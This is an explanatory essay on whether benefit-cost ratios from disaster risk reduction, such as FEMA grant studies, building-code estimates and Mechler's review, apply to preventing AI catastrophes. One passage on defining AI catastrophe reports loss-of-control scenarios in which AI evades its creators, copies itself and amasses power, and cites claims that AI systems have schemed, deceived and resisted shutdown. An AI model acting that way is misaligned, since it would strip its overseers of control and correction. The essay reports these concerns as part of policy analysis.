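# Do benefit-cost ratios from disaster risk reduction apply to preventing AI catastrophes?

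## Benefit-cost ratios and the claim that they apply to AI

Disaster risk reduction is the work that governments, aid agencies and households do before a flood, earthquake, storm or epidemic to limit the harm. It includes prevention (which disaster specialists often call mitigation), or spending that lowers the probability of an event or the damage it does, and preparedness, or spending on warnings, stockpiles and plans that improve the response once an event begins. Economists judge whether a measure is worth the money by its benefit-cost ratio, which is the present value of its benefits divided by the present value of its costs. A ratio above 1 means the benefits exceed the costs. In public debate, people usually express the ratio as a claim that one dollar spent now saves four, six or fifteen dollars later.

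Claims that disaster prevention saves more than it costs are common. UNDRR, the United Nations office for disaster risk reduction, presents its 2025 global assessment as clear evidence that investing before disasters saves money. PreventionWeb, its website for practitioners, has a page called *Business case for DRR* that lists returns on such investments and was last updated in January 2026. The listed returns per dollar are $4 for sturdier infrastructure in low- and middle-income countries, $11 for adopting modern American building codes, $13 for preparedness in the United States, $15 for preparedness according to a 2009 study, and up to $68 for preparing communities in poorer regions for the health effects of climate change. The editors ask readers to cite the original study and not to use a statistic out of context.

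Some writers have applied these ratios to catastrophes that have never happened, including AI disasters. One example is a UK policy practitioner's online reply to a draft book chapter, *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* In the chapter, Shulman and Thornley estimated, on deliberately cautious assumptions, that a ten-year package of US measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters would return about $1.60 per dollar. The practitioner replied that 1.6 would not persuade a government with other uses for its money, and that 3 to 1 was a reasonable bar and 5 to 1 a good case. The practitioner then made a separate estimate, using published ratios for natural hazards as a prior, or starting estimate to be adjusted with further evidence. These included 11 to 1 for building codes, 7 to 1 for flood mitigation and 4 to 1 for altering existing buildings. After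 adding some studies of pandemic planning and drug stockpiles, the practitioner settled on about 10 to 1, or a little less, for additional spending on disaster preparedness.

The practitioner hedged this sensibly. The collection listed widely different ratios, including about 1 to 1 for making schools earthquake-resistant and 60 to 1 for low flood walls and raised houses, and the practitioner found little solid evidence that returns are higher for bigger disasters. Still, the practitioner gave the 10 to 1 ratio in response to a calculation that includes AI safety research, and none of the data behind the ratio came from AI.

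The other instance is in a journal article by applied economists at National Chung-Hsing University in Taiwan. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) counts artificial intelligence among the global catastrophic risks and estimates the value of halving all such risks that are not purely natural. In the introduction, the economists cite a "median" ratio of about 4 to 1 for disaster measures and infer that even highly uncertain risk reduction makes economic sense. Their source, Mechler's *Reviewing estimates of the economic efficiency of disaster risk management* (2016), reports a simple average, not a median: 3.7 over 39 analyses with ratios from 0.08 to 50. When ratios vary that much, a few large values can lift the average well above the typical project's ratio. A more serious problem is that Mechler kept only analyses that attached probabilities to events.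 The 4 to 1 therefore describes hazards whose frequency someone had estimated, and the economists themselves point out that no frequency data exist for global catastrophes. Their own results come from a simulation of how long humanity survives and do not depend on the 4 to 1.

### The figure, the method and the lesson

Three things might carry over from disasters to AI, and writers easily confuse them. The figure is a ratio such as 4 to 1 or 10 to 1, which the practitioner and the Taiwanese economists borrow. The method is to estimate how likely an event is, what it would cost and how much a measure would help, then compare the result with the price of the measure. Shulman and Thornley borrow the method, and their 1.6 comes from their own inputs, not from flood studies. The lesson is the general finding that societies spend too little on prevention.

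Writing on AI often repeats the lesson without citing a ratio. Gangu (2018), in the *Harvard Business Review*, offered natural disasters as a template for AI risk and recommended recovery plans, redundant systems and an AI equivalent of tsunami warnings. In October 2024, as Florida waited for Hurricane Milton, Center for AI Policy's *Preparedness* (2024) called on the US government to extend its disaster war games to AI. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, an online essay, points to the system that humanitarian agencies developed after the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which names a lead agency in advance for each sector, such as shelter or health. The complaint about underspending also appears in writing on AI. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), whose title uses the slang term for the probability that AI ends in catastrophe, compares the roughly $50 million spent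 on reducing catastrophic AI risk in 2020 with the billions spent on making AI more capable, and calls the underinvestment colossal.

Even in disaster economics, though, better prevention doesn't always require more spending. *Natural Hazards, UnNatural Disasters*, a World Bank and United Nations report, concludes: "Prevention pays, but you do not always have to pay more for prevention." It gives the example of a government publishing its maps of flood plains and earthquake faults, which costs little and lets people protect themselves.

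Borrowing the figure, the method or the lesson from disaster risk reduction requires different evidence in each case. The figure applies to AI only if safety measures resemble flood walls and building codes in what they cost, how well they work and how often the danger occurs. The method can be used without that resemblance, provided that someone can supply usable estimates. The lesson doesn't depend on any number, but it applies only if the reasons governments neglect floods are also present for AI.

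### How a ratio comes about: a flood wall

Suppose a town can build a flood wall for $10 million. Without the wall (the counterfactual), a 100-year flood would do $200 million of damage. The wall would prevent 80% of that, or $160 million. The "100 years" is the return period, the average time between floods of at least that size. Each year carries a 1% chance of such a flood, so two can come in one decade, and the chance of at least one in any 50 years is about 40%.

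With a 1% chance of a flood each year, the wall's expected saving is 1% of $160 million, or $1.6 million a year. Over a working life of 50 years this adds up to $80 million, or $8 for every dollar of the wall's $10 million cost. The return would be $16 per dollar only if the flood were certain to come, once, straight away.

The remaining step is discounting. Analysts reduce future costs and benefits by a yearly percentage, the discount rate, to compare them with present ones, because money available now has other uses. A dollar saved 50 years from now is worth 23 cents today at a rate of 3% and 3 cents at 7%. The US office that reviews federal regulations has instructed agencies to calculate with both rates, and using 7% instead of 3% nearly halves the wall's benefit-cost ratio.

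| Assumption about the flood | Benefit in present value | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Certain to come once, now | $160 million | 16 |
| 1% a year for 50 years, no discounting | $80 million | 8 |
| 1% a year for 50 years, 3% discount rate | $41 million | 4.1 |
| 1% a year for 50 years, 7% discount rate | $22 million | 2.2 |

All four rows describe the same wall and the same river. The mistake in the top row is common. Mechler left 13 of 52 analyses out of his average because of it, and well-known organizations publish figures that can lead readers to make it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Beyond the Payoff* (2025) estimates that each dollar not invested in resilience loses $22.60 of future economic activity, but every scenario behind that number assumes that a disaster strikes in 2035. If the real chance of such a disaster were one in ten, the expected loss would be $2.26. The $13 on the United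 Nations list also assumes that a disaster happens. It comes from the Chamber's *The Preparedness Payoff*, which modeled 25 disasters and found a median saving of $7 in economic costs after an event, then added $6 of avoided damage that the model had assumed from the start. These numbers may be fair estimates of what happens once a disaster has struck, but they have to be multiplied by the probability of the disaster before they can be used as benefit-cost ratios.

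Rivers produce floods of many sizes, and analysts summarize them in a loss-exceedance curve, which gives the yearly probability that losses exceed each amount. If a town has only two kinds of flood, a 10-year flood that costs $20 million and the 100-year flood that costs $200 million, its chance of losing at least $20 million in a year is 10% and its chance of losing $200 million is 1%. The area under the curve is the expected annual loss, which is the sum of the losses from all possible events in a year, each weighted by its probability. Here it is $20 million times 10%, plus the further $180 million times 1%, or $3.8 million. A protective measure lowers the curve, and the area between the old and new curves is its yearly benefit. If the wall also kept out the smaller flood entirely, it would save $3.4 million a year instead of $1.6 million, and the benefit-cost ratio at a 3% discount rate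 would rise from 4.1 to 8.7.

Much of the return on flood protection can thus come from ordinary floods, which is one reason Mechler's average ratio is higher for floods than for earthquakes. A measure that works only against the rarest and largest events yields no return from smaller, more frequent ones.

The example so far has counted only property. To count deaths, agencies use the value of a statistical life, which is the total people will pay for small risk reductions that together prevent one expected death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,180 to cut their own risk of dying by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $11.8 million to prevent one expected death. That is the US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021, which Shulman and Thornley quote along with its range of about $7 million to $16.5 million. Gilson (2026), explaining the economist Charles Jones's work on AI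 risk for Stanford's business school, gives $10 million as the figure in general federal use. The estimates come from surveys and from behavior, especially the extra wages people accept for dangerous jobs.

Suppose the 100-year flood would also kill ten people and the wall would save eight of them. Valuing each life at $11.8 million, with a 1% chance of the flood each year, adds $0.94 million to the annual benefit and raises the ratio at 3% from 4.1 to 6.5. The low and high ends of the official range for the value of a life would give 5.6 and 7.5. The choice of value changes the town's ratio by about 1 in either direction. It matters far more for a catastrophe that kills billions, because lives make up nearly all of the loss. Shulman and Thornley's calculation counts American lives and no property.

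The ratio of 4.1 is also an average over the whole $10 million. Suppose a lower wall for $5 million would stop 60% of the damage, the full wall 80%, and an extra-high wall for $15 million 85%. At the 3% rate, and leaving deaths aside, the first $5 million returns $6.20 per dollar, the next $5 million $2.10, and the last $5 million about 50 cents. The marginal ratio, which is the return on the next dollar, is below 1 for the last $5 million, so the town should stop at the $10 million wall. Yet the average ratio on the whole $15 million is still 2.9, so a press release could truthfully report that each dollar spent saved almost $3, even though the last $5 million lost money.

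Computer security has a similar, well-known result. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Gordon and Loeb showed in 2002 that, under broad assumptions about how spending reduces the chance of a breach, the best amount to invest never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss and is often far less, because the marginal return to protection falls steeply. The 2026 work applies this limit to companies' controls on AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own.

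A government deciding whether to spend more needs the marginal ratio, the benefit per extra dollar spent, but published disaster ratios are mostly averages over particular projects. The practitioner presented the 10 to 1 ratio as marginal but drew on such averages. Little may have been spent on AI safety so far, in which case the next dollar could bring more benefit than an average from flood control suggests, or less if the available measures do not work.

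### Four inputs

Stripped down, the calculation has four inputs:

Benefit-cost ratio = (probability × loss × effectiveness) ÷ cost

Effectiveness is the percentage by which a given amount of spending lowers an event's probability or damage. In the flood wall example, a 1% chance of a flood each year for fifty years, discounted at 3%, adds up to 0.257 expected floods. Multiplying that by a loss of $200 million and an effectiveness of 80%, then dividing by the $10 million cost, gives the earlier ratio of 4.1.

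Writers on unprecedented risks often combine probability and effectiveness into one number, the reduction in probability that a program would cause. Shulman and Thornley, for example, judge that their package would lower the ten-year risk of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. With the cost and the loss fixed, analysts can instead solve for the break-even risk reduction, the smallest fall in probability at which a measure's benefits cover its costs. A $10 billion program against an event that would cost $10 trillion breaks even, before discounting, if it lowers the probability by 0.1 percentage points. Analysts then don't have to guess how effective the program is, but someone still has to judge whether a reduction of that size is believable.

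For a flood wall, the probability of a flood comes from river records, the loss from surveys of buildings, the wall's effectiveness from engineering, and the cost from builders' bids. Mechler cautions that even for natural hazards, the probability may rest on a handful of observations. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that there are no observations of the catastrophes they study. Whether benefit-cost ratios apply to AI therefore depends on where a writer gets each of the four numbers and how far wrong it could be. Because the ratio is proportional to the probability, a probability that is ten times too high makes the ratio ten times too high, however carefully the other numbers were estimated.

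An AI catastrophe is an event, caused by AI systems or their misuse, that kills very many people or permanently disempowers humanity. It could result from misuse, loss of control or an accident. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026), a briefing from the Federation of American Scientists, lists large-scale cyberattacks, manipulated information and the spread of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons as forms of misuse. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes loss of control as an AI evading its creators, acquiring resources, copying itself and amassing power. Gruetzemacher (2026), who proposes a plan for managing such incidents, considers loss of control a legitimate near-term concern because researchers have already observed AI systems that scheme, deceive and resist shutdown. An accident could happen without a hostile user or a system that works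 against its makers, as in Gangu's warning about connected devices failing together across the world. The faulty CrowdStrike software update of July 2024 involved no misbehaving AI, but it illustrates the mechanism on a small scale. It disabled millions of Windows computers and cost Fortune 500 companies an estimated $5.4 billion.

*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* defines a catastrophe as harm on the scale of a major natural disaster or worse, while Shulman and Thornley count only events that kill at least 5 billion people. The lower threshold includes events that are more probable but cause far smaller losses, so the benefit-cost formula cannot combine a probability estimated under one definition with a loss estimated under the other.

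## Engineering models: how American studies reached four, six and eleven dollars per dollar

The best-known American ratios come from repeating the flood-wall calculation for many buildings and adding up the results. The National Institute of Building Sciences, which Congress chartered to bring together the building industry, consumers and government, published them. In 2005, its *Natural Hazard Mitigation Saves* estimated that federal prevention grants return $4 per dollar. A much larger edition, *Natural Hazard Mitigation Saves* (2019), raised that to $6 and added an estimate of $11 for modern building codes. The UK practitioner's ratios for codes, flood mitigation and altered buildings match the 2019 figures, so the 10 to 1 estimate is probably based largely on these models.

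### From a list of buildings to a ratio

An engineering loss model starts with an inventory of the buildings in each area, including their number, construction, floor height, replacement cost and number of occupants. Engineers combine this with the hazard, which is the yearly probability at each location that water will reach a given depth, wind a given speed or shaking a given strength. A damage function connects the two by giving the share of a building's value that each depth, speed or strength would destroy. Similar functions give the number of deaths and injuries and the days a business stays shut. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) distributes software called Hazus that contains versions of these parts, and the institute's teams used it for much of their work.

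The engineers run the model with and without the measure and count the drop in expected annual loss as the yearly benefit, as with the flood wall.

In an example with invented odds and damage, a new $300,000 house on a flood plain has a 1% chance each year of a flood one foot deep on the ground floor and a 0.2% chance of one three feet deep. One foot of water destroys 15% of the house's value, two feet 22% and three feet 30%. The expected annual loss is $450 from the smaller flood and $180 from the larger one, or $630 in total. Raising the house by a foot during construction keeps the smaller flood out and reduces the larger one to two feet, so the expected annual loss falls to $132, a saving of $498 a year.

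For its main results, the 2019 team assumed that buildings last 75 years and used a discount rate of 2.2%, roughly the cost of borrowing after inflation. With those assumptions, a dollar saved every year is worth $36.60 today, and the extra foot is worth about $18,200. Raising a house by a foot adds about 1% to its construction cost, here $3,000, so the ratio is 6. Nationally, the same rule also has a ratio of 6, since it adds $90 million to the cost of each year's new construction and avoids $550 million in losses.

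The model's main inputs come from outside it. For mobile homes in earthquakes, the team could use records of collapses near the epicenter of the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake in California. For most other buildings, it calculated earthquake damage with a 20-year-old method of structural analysis, because newer tools could not handle so many types of building. Even for familiar hazards, the results vary considerably. Building houses and shops to a stricter hurricane standard returns 5.3 to 1 in the main calculation, but 3.5 if the design wind speed is 5 miles per hour lower and 8.0 if it is 5 miles per hour higher. Wind speeds vary by more than that within a single coastal county. For a catastrophe without precedent, engineers have no records of damage from which to derive a damage function.

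### Four to one: the 2005 study

The House Appropriations Committee wanted evidence that prevention produces future savings, so it directed FEMA to pay for the independent study published in 2005. The institute's Multihazard Mitigation Council examined three FEMA programs that made more than 5,400 grants between 1993 and 2003. Some grants paid for physical work, such as buying out flood-prone houses or strengthening buildings against wind and earthquakes, while others paid for risk assessments, education or the adoption of stronger building codes.

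Analysts estimated the benefits of a statistically representative sample of the grants and applied the result to all of them. They found $14 billion of benefits, in present value, for $3.5 billion of spending. They also expected the work to save more than 220 lives and prevent almost 4,700 injuries over about 50 years. A separate part of the study, based partly on interviews, looked at eight communities that had received grants and found that the grants often led to further prevention work without federal money. The council took this as a sign that 4 to 1 was too low.

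The $14 billion is the benefit to society as a whole, including lives saved and avoided losses to business, wetlands and historic buildings. The council estimated that the federal treasury alone saved $3.65 per dollar spent, through lower disaster relief and higher tax receipts. Politicians did not always keep to these definitions. Writing for RMS, a catastrophe modeling company, Robert Muir-Wood quotes a Florida congressman who said in 2011 that every dollar spent on mitigation saves four dollars of cleanup and rebuilding after storms.

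The National Institute of Building Sciences has also complained that people used the 4 to 1 ratio "to justify all types of mitigation strategies," even though it had stated that the ratio described only work that FEMA's grants paid for. In 2019 the institute therefore published five ratios instead of one overall ratio.

### The five ratios of 2019

The table gives the ratios by hazard from the institute's fact sheets, *Mitigation Saves* (2020). A dash marks a combination the team did not estimate.

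| Hazard | Adopting modern codes | Exceeding codes | Altering existing private buildings | Utilities and transport | Federal grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| River flood | 6 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Hurricane surge | – | 7 | – | – | – |
| Wind | 10 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Earthquake | 12 | 4 | 13 | 3 | 3 |
| Wildfire at the edge of towns | – | 4 | 2 | – | 3 |
| Overall | 11 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Cost | $1 billion a year | $4 billion a year | $520 billion | $0.6 billion | $27 billion |
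| Benefit | $13 billion a year | $16 billion a year | $2,200 billion | $2.5 billion | $160 billion |

The 11 to 1 ratio compares buildings that meet the 2018 model codes with the same buildings designed roughly as they would have been around 1990. It averages almost thirty years of revisions, so it doesn't estimate the return on the next one. Anyone who applies it to AI safety is relying on the record of a mature system of rules, in which each edition corrected failures that earlier storms and earthquakes had exposed. For example, the wind requirements grew stricter after Hurricane Andrew tore roofs off houses in 1992.

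The team distinguished average from marginal returns more carefully when it studied building beyond the codes. For floods, wind and earthquakes, it raised the standard step by step in each place and stopped where the next step would cost more than it saved. In the most earthquake-prone areas, this meant buildings three times as strong and stiff as the code requires, but most of the country's new buildings needed no change. The 4 to 1 ratio is therefore an average for places where exceeding the code saves more than it costs, and the last step in each place may return little more than a dollar per dollar spent.

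The ratio of 4 for existing private buildings covers 15 measures, from buying out houses on flood plains to latching kitchen cabinets. It depends heavily on the cost of making 2.5 million homes near wildland comply with the wildfire code, which could be anywhere from $53 billion to $240 billion. The work would save $430 billion. The institute used the high cost estimate. With the low one, the wildfire ratio would be 8 instead of 2, and the overall ratio for existing buildings would be nearly 7.

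The ratio for utilities and transport rests on the least evidence. For the institute's interim report, *Natural Hazard Mitigation Saves* (2018), the team reviewed 859 grants from the federal Economic Development Administration. Only 16 were for protecting such infrastructure from natural hazards, and 12 of those had enough data. The team added several calculations for water, power and bridges on the West Coast, and calls the results case studies.

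The 6 to 1 ratio covers 23 years of grants from FEMA, the Economic Development Administration and the Department of Housing and Urban Development. The team again used a sample, sorting the grants into groups and drawing some from each. It then applied the sample's average ratio to everything the agencies had spent. The sampled flood projects, mostly purchases of flood-prone houses, saved about $7 per dollar spent. The agencies had spent $11.5 billion on flood projects, so the estimated savings were $82 billion. The wildfire ratio comes from only 25 grants.

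### What the benefits consist of

Property damage accounts for less of the benefit than the phrase "saves six dollars" suggests. An earlier edition of the fact sheets, *Mitigation Saves*, breaks down the benefits of the federal grants:

| Benefit of 23 years of federal grants | Billions of dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, injuries and post-traumatic stress avoided | 68.1 | 43% |
| Property damage avoided | 58.1 | 37% |
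| Temporary housing and direct business losses avoided | 12.9 | 8% |
| Insurers' overheads and profit saved | 10.5 | 7% |
| Business losses in the wider economy avoided | 6.3 | 4% |
| Public services kept running | 2.0 | 1% |

The grants return $2.10 per dollar on property alone and $3.30 on everything except casualties. The team left out other losses it could not price, such as family heirlooms, pets and damage to a community's way of life, so in that respect its totals are too low.

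Almost all of the casualty benefit comes from wind grants, which paid for tornado safe rooms, hurricane shutters and similar measures. Of the $70 billion in benefits credited to these grants, $62 billion is the value of deaths, injuries and trauma avoided. The remaining $8 billion is less than the grants' $13.6 billion cost. Safe rooms are meant to save lives, so this doesn't make the grants a poor investment, but the 5 to 1 ratio for wind is only as reliable as the estimated number of casualties avoided and the dollar value assigned to each.

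For all grants together, the $68 billion is the value of preventing about 1 million injuries, 600 deaths and 4,000 cases of post-traumatic stress disorder. At the Department of Transportation's $11.8 million per life, 600 deaths come to about $7 billion. The injuries must therefore account for roughly $60 billion, an average of about $60,000 each, even though the team estimates that perhaps nine in ten would not need hospital treatment. The 6 to 1 ratio depends on a very large number of mostly minor injuries. In the 2019 study, the grants prevent about 1,600 injuries for every death they prevent, compared with about 21 in the 2005 study.

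The rise from 4 to 6 is poor evidence that prevention has become more worthwhile, because the institute changed its method between the two studies. It added trauma, insurers' overheads and search-and-rescue costs to the losses it counted, included grants from two more agencies, and lengthened the assumed life of a building from 50 to 75 years. At a 2.2% discount rate, the longer life alone raises the present value of a constant yearly saving by about a fifth.

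This problem affects the building code figures less. Avoided property damage makes up 87% of the benefit from the flood requirement and 56% from the hurricane requirements, and the institute's breakdown for these two hazards includes no casualties.

### Discounting money but not lives

The 2019 report's ratios for codes, stricter designs and federal grants all stay above 1 at the official discount rates of 3% and 7%.

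| Measure | 2.2% | 3% | 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopting modern codes | 11 | 8 or 9 | 5 |
| Exceeding codes | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| All federal grants | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Flood grants | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| Wind grants | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Earthquake grants | 3 | 2 | 1.3 |
| Wildfire grants | 3 | 2 | 1.3 |

(The 2019 report prints both 8 and 9 for codes at 3%.)

The return on the wind grants hardly changes when the discount rate rises from 2.2% to 7%, although the increase should cut the present value of a steady 75-year saving by about 60%. This is because the team discounted money but not casualties, so a death avoided in 2080 counts in full while a roof saved that year counts for almost nothing. If the casualties avoided were spread evenly over 75 years and discounted like money, the wind grants would return about $2.80 per dollar at 2.2% and $1.10 at 7%. All the grants together would return about $1.70 at 7%,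 compared with the $4 the institute reports.

People disagree about which treatment is right. A death is no less bad for happening later, which favors the institute's approach. But money not spent today could earn interest and save more lives later. The choice, like the value placed on each life, matters most in calculations about global catastrophe.

### A modeled saving and an observed one

The $160 billion in savings is calculated, not measured. Most of it is the model's estimate of losses that will be avoided in storms and earthquakes over the coming decades. In January 2018, Insurance Journal's *Federal Disaster Mitigation Saves $6 for Every $1 Spent* quoted Henry Green, the institute's president, defending the savings as "fact-based numbers that are gathered through government agencies." That is a fair description of the spending records and many of the inputs, but not of the savings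 themselves.

The team checked whether its results were plausible. Floods and storms killed about 100 Americans a year from 2006 to 2010, and perhaps 200 a year over a longer period that includes Hurricane Katrina. In the model, each year's grants prevent about 30 deaths, which the team considered reasonable as an order of magnitude. The injury estimate was harder to check. The team compared its 1,600 injuries per death with a survey of the 1994 Northridge earthquake in Los Angeles, which suggested that for each death, about 250 people had injuries needing a hospital, 500 were treated by medical staff elsewhere and nearly 7,000 treated themselves. The model's figure falls within that range, but the range is very wide and comes from an earthquake, while most of the casualty benefit comes from wind.

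Individual disasters provide something closer to an observed saving. The fact sheets cite the brewer Anheuser-Busch, which spent $11 million strengthening a Los Angeles brewery just before the Northridge earthquake and saved $2 billion. That saving still depends on an estimate of the damage an unstrengthened brewery would have suffered. The return of about 180 to 1, like the 16 to 1 for the flood wall, also applies only because the disaster came almost at once. Finding out whether prevention has lowered losses in general requires a different kind of study, which compares what places spent with what they later lost.

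Selection also raises the ratios. According to RAND, a research organization, a project must show a ratio of at least 1 to qualify for a FEMA mitigation grant. Muir-Wood concludes that the 2005 study confirmed the skill of FEMA's experts in choosing projects but gave no information about prevention in general. Even the conclusion about skill may be too favorable. The 2019 study relied on Hazus and FEMA's own benefit-cost tool, so if these methods overstate the damage a project prevents, the error can help the project win a grant and then raise its measured return.

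There is little evidence of how much such errors might affect the most widely quoted ratio, the one for federal grants. The team did vary its assumptions for exceeding building codes. For earthquakes, for example, the main ratio of 3.6 moved only between 2.3 and 4.0. The team decided that further tests of the federal grants were unnecessary because the results resembled those of 2005.

The funders had an interest in the outcome. According to the National Institute of Building Sciences, the Department of Housing and Urban Development paid for the 2019 edition, and FEMA and the Economic Development Administration helped pay for earlier ones. All three agencies run grants that the study evaluates. Other sponsors included the International Code Council, which writes the model codes that returned 11 to 1, and an insurance industry institute whose hurricane standard the team used as its example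 of exceeding the code. The National Institute of Building Sciences says sponsors only supplied information, and 24 outside experts on four committees reviewed the work. The report is also detailed enough for readers to redo some of the arithmetic, as with the discounting of casualties above.

### The ratios and the federal budget

Evidence of a high return has not protected FEMA's grants to cities and states for work before disasters. The first Trump administration's initial budget request would have halved them, and the institute published its 6-to-1 ratio while that proposal was still under debate.

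Michael Baker International's *Tidal Basin-Michael Baker_BRIC 2026 Webinar* (2026), a consultants' briefing for applicants to one of FEMA's grant programs, reports that the discount rate for FEMA's benefit-cost analyses is back at 7% after changes by the White House budget office in 2025. The consultants warn that projects will have to show stronger and more immediate benefits to qualify. In the 2019 study, earthquake and wildfire grants returned an average of only 1.3 at that rate, so many individual projects would presumably fall below 1 and become ineligible, even though their buildings and hazards had not changed. A higher discount rate lowers the ratio most for long-lasting protection, because more of its benefit lies decades away.

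## Reviews of case studies: the average of four and its weaknesses

The American ratios describe one country and come largely from one family of models. Elsewhere, aid agencies, development banks and universities have calculated ratios for single projects, such as a river embankment in India or a flood warning system in Fiji. Several reviewers have collected these ratios to find out whether prevention is generally worth its cost.

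The average of 3.7 that the Taiwanese economists borrowed comes from Mechler, and the table breaks it down by hazard.

| Hazard | Analyses | Average ratio | Range | Average in the 2005 American study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood | 21 | 4.6 | 0.1–30 | 5.0 |
| Earthquake | 8 | 3.0 | 0.08–15.6 | 1.5 |
| Wind | 7 | 2.6 | 0.05–50 | 3.9 |
| Landslide and avalanche | 2 | 1.5 | 0.1–3.7 | – |
| Drought | 1 | 2.2 | 1.3–2.2 | – |
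| All | 39 | 3.7 | 0.08–50 | 4.0 |

(Mechler prints 0.08 as the lowest ratio overall, although the wind estimates go down to 0.05.)

Without the flood analyses, the average would be 2.6. Mechler gave each analysis the same weight, so a project in a few villages counts as much as a program for a capital city. His 3.7 doesn't independently confirm the American 4, because the 2005 study is among the works he reviewed. The ratio of 50 at the top of his range matches the highest ratio among that study's wind grants.

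Shreve and Kelman (2014), in *Does mitigation save?*, had already collected original studies that reported benefit-cost ratios for any hazard, place or scale. Many of the ratios favored prevention. But analysts had too rarely tested how much their results depended on their assumptions, or considered climate change, how long the benefits would last, or what harm a measure might do.

Shreve and Kelman also looked into the claim, usually credited to the World Bank, that a dollar of prevention saves seven. They found writers repeating it without a source, so nobody can check which hazards and measures it covers, what discount rate it uses or whether someone assumed that a disaster would happen. The claim is unrelated to the 7 to 1 ratio for American flood grants, which has a published derivation.

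The largest of the three reviews, *Enhancing efficiency in humanitarian action through reducing risk* (2021), covers 157 cases from 49 countries. Hugenbusch and Neumann, working for a coalition of German aid organizations, found that 139 of the cases, or 89%, had a ratio above 1. A single enormous ratio can't distort a count like this, but Hugenbusch and Neumann took each analyst's central estimate at face value. For 40 of the 84 physical works, such as dikes and strengthened buildings, at least the low end of the estimated range was below 1. They also didn't exclude cases that ignored probability, and in 66 of the 157 the analysts mostly didn't say where their information about the hazard came from.

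### Disasters treated as certain

Mechler notes that the literature contains ratios of 100 to 1 and even more than 1,000 to 1, which he links to the mistake of treating a disaster as certain.

Mechler's supplementary table includes several examples. One study estimated a ratio of about 100 for American paper and feed companies by comparing their losses in the hurricanes of 1972 and 1975. A Red Cross study of mangroves planted along the coast of Vietnam reported ratios from 3 to 105, depending partly on whether it counted the carbon the trees absorb. It assumed a damaging storm every ten years. A study of early warning systems in Asia reported a ratio of 559 without discounting the benefits.

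Under the flood wall's assumptions (a 1% chance each year for 50 years and a 3% discount rate), a ratio of 100 of this kind would fall to about 26. Even that may be too high, because analysts who look for savings after a storm tend to study the places it hit.

Benefit-cost analysis seems to be improving. Hugenbusch and Neumann found no case published after 2013 with an average ratio above 7, and they think analysts have become more realistic. Mechler suggests something similar about the studies that found some projects were not worth their cost.

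### Harms and running costs left out

A benefit-cost ratio can fall a long way when analysts look at what a project did after it was built, as with the embankments along the Rohini river in northern India. Kull, Mechler and Hochrainer-Stigler (2013) examined flood protection in India and Pakistan in *Probabilistic cost-benefit analysis of disaster risk management in a development context*, and Mechler summarizes their work on the Rohini. Using official costs, standard engineering estimates of the floods avoided since 1973 and a 10% discount rate, they first got a ratio of about 4.6.

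They then corrected the inputs one at a time. Using the real cost of compensating people for their land cut the ratio roughly in half. Poor maintenance had let the embankments fail in places, and allowing for this brought the ratio down to about 1.6. Finally, they included the harm that embankments do, for example by trapping water on farmland and making people ill, which left a ratio of about 1.0. Mechler considers the assumptions behind that last step conservative. He concludes that nobody can say with confidence that the embankments were worth building.

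The analysts had overrated the embankments by assuming they would work as designed, and none of these corrections concerned the probability of a flood. The Rohini case doesn't prove that flood protection fails in general, since Kull and colleagues found the measures in their case studies economically efficient overall, and combinations of measures did better than single ones. But few projects are re-examined this way. Only 41 of the 157 cases in the 2021 review were evaluations of finished projects, and analysts did most of those before the project had delivered all its benefits.

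Hugenbusch and Neumann believe that published ratios are usually too low, because analysts tend to count the costs in full but leave out benefits that are hard to price. They cite a study of an earthquake-resistant bridge in Missouri, where the detours after a collapse could cost 5 to 20 times as much as the direct damage. Their point is fair for bridges, but the Rohini analysts left out costs as well as benefits, so a ratio can err in either direction.

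### The value of a life in Istanbul

After earthquakes killed more than 18,000 people in northwest Turkey in 1999, Smyth, Altay and colleagues examined whether it would pay to strengthen a typical apartment building in Istanbul, in *Probabilistic Benefit-Cost Analysis for Earthquake Damage Mitigation*. They compared the existing building with three strengthened versions, one with braces, one with partial shear walls and one with full shear walls. Shear walls are stiff walls that resist sideways movement.

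They simulated earthquakes of different strengths on a computer and estimated each version's probability of slight, moderate or major damage or collapse. Engineers call the resulting graphs fragility curves, which serve the same purpose as the damage functions in the American models.

According to Mechler, bracing the building lost money over every period from one year to fifty when only property was counted. With deaths also counted, at $400,000 each, it paid for itself over periods longer than ten years. KC, in *Cost Benefit Studies on Disaster Risk Reduction in Developing Countries*, a World Bank note on 17 cases, likewise reports that no measure passed a cost-benefit test without the value of lives, and that two passed at $1 million per death. Smyth and colleagues are more positive in their own summary, calling all the measures desirable except over the shortest periods. They add that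 this holds for a wide range of values of human life, so they are evidently counting deaths. A later study of Istanbul by IIASA (2012), an international research institute in Austria, also found that strengthening paid for itself only when lives saved were counted.

The result therefore depends on the value placed on a life, and analysts disagree widely about it. In the 2021 review, the cases that included such a value used figures from $35,000 to $6 million. One Indian study used an average daily wage of about 35 rupees, then less than a dollar.

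The probability of strong shaking was also in dispute, although Istanbul has an unusually long record of earthquakes. Smyth and colleagues quote seismologists who put the chance within 30 years at 15% to 25% from the historical rate alone, and at 47% to 77% after allowing for the strain that had built up on the fault and the stress added by the 1999 earthquakes. Using the second range would roughly triple the benefit-cost ratio.

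### Which projects analysts study

Floods make up 61 of the 157 cases in the 2021 review, and earthquakes only 11. Hugenbusch and Neumann found no cases for volcanoes, heat waves, wildfires or epidemics. An average across "disasters" is therefore weighted towards floods, with some storms and droughts.

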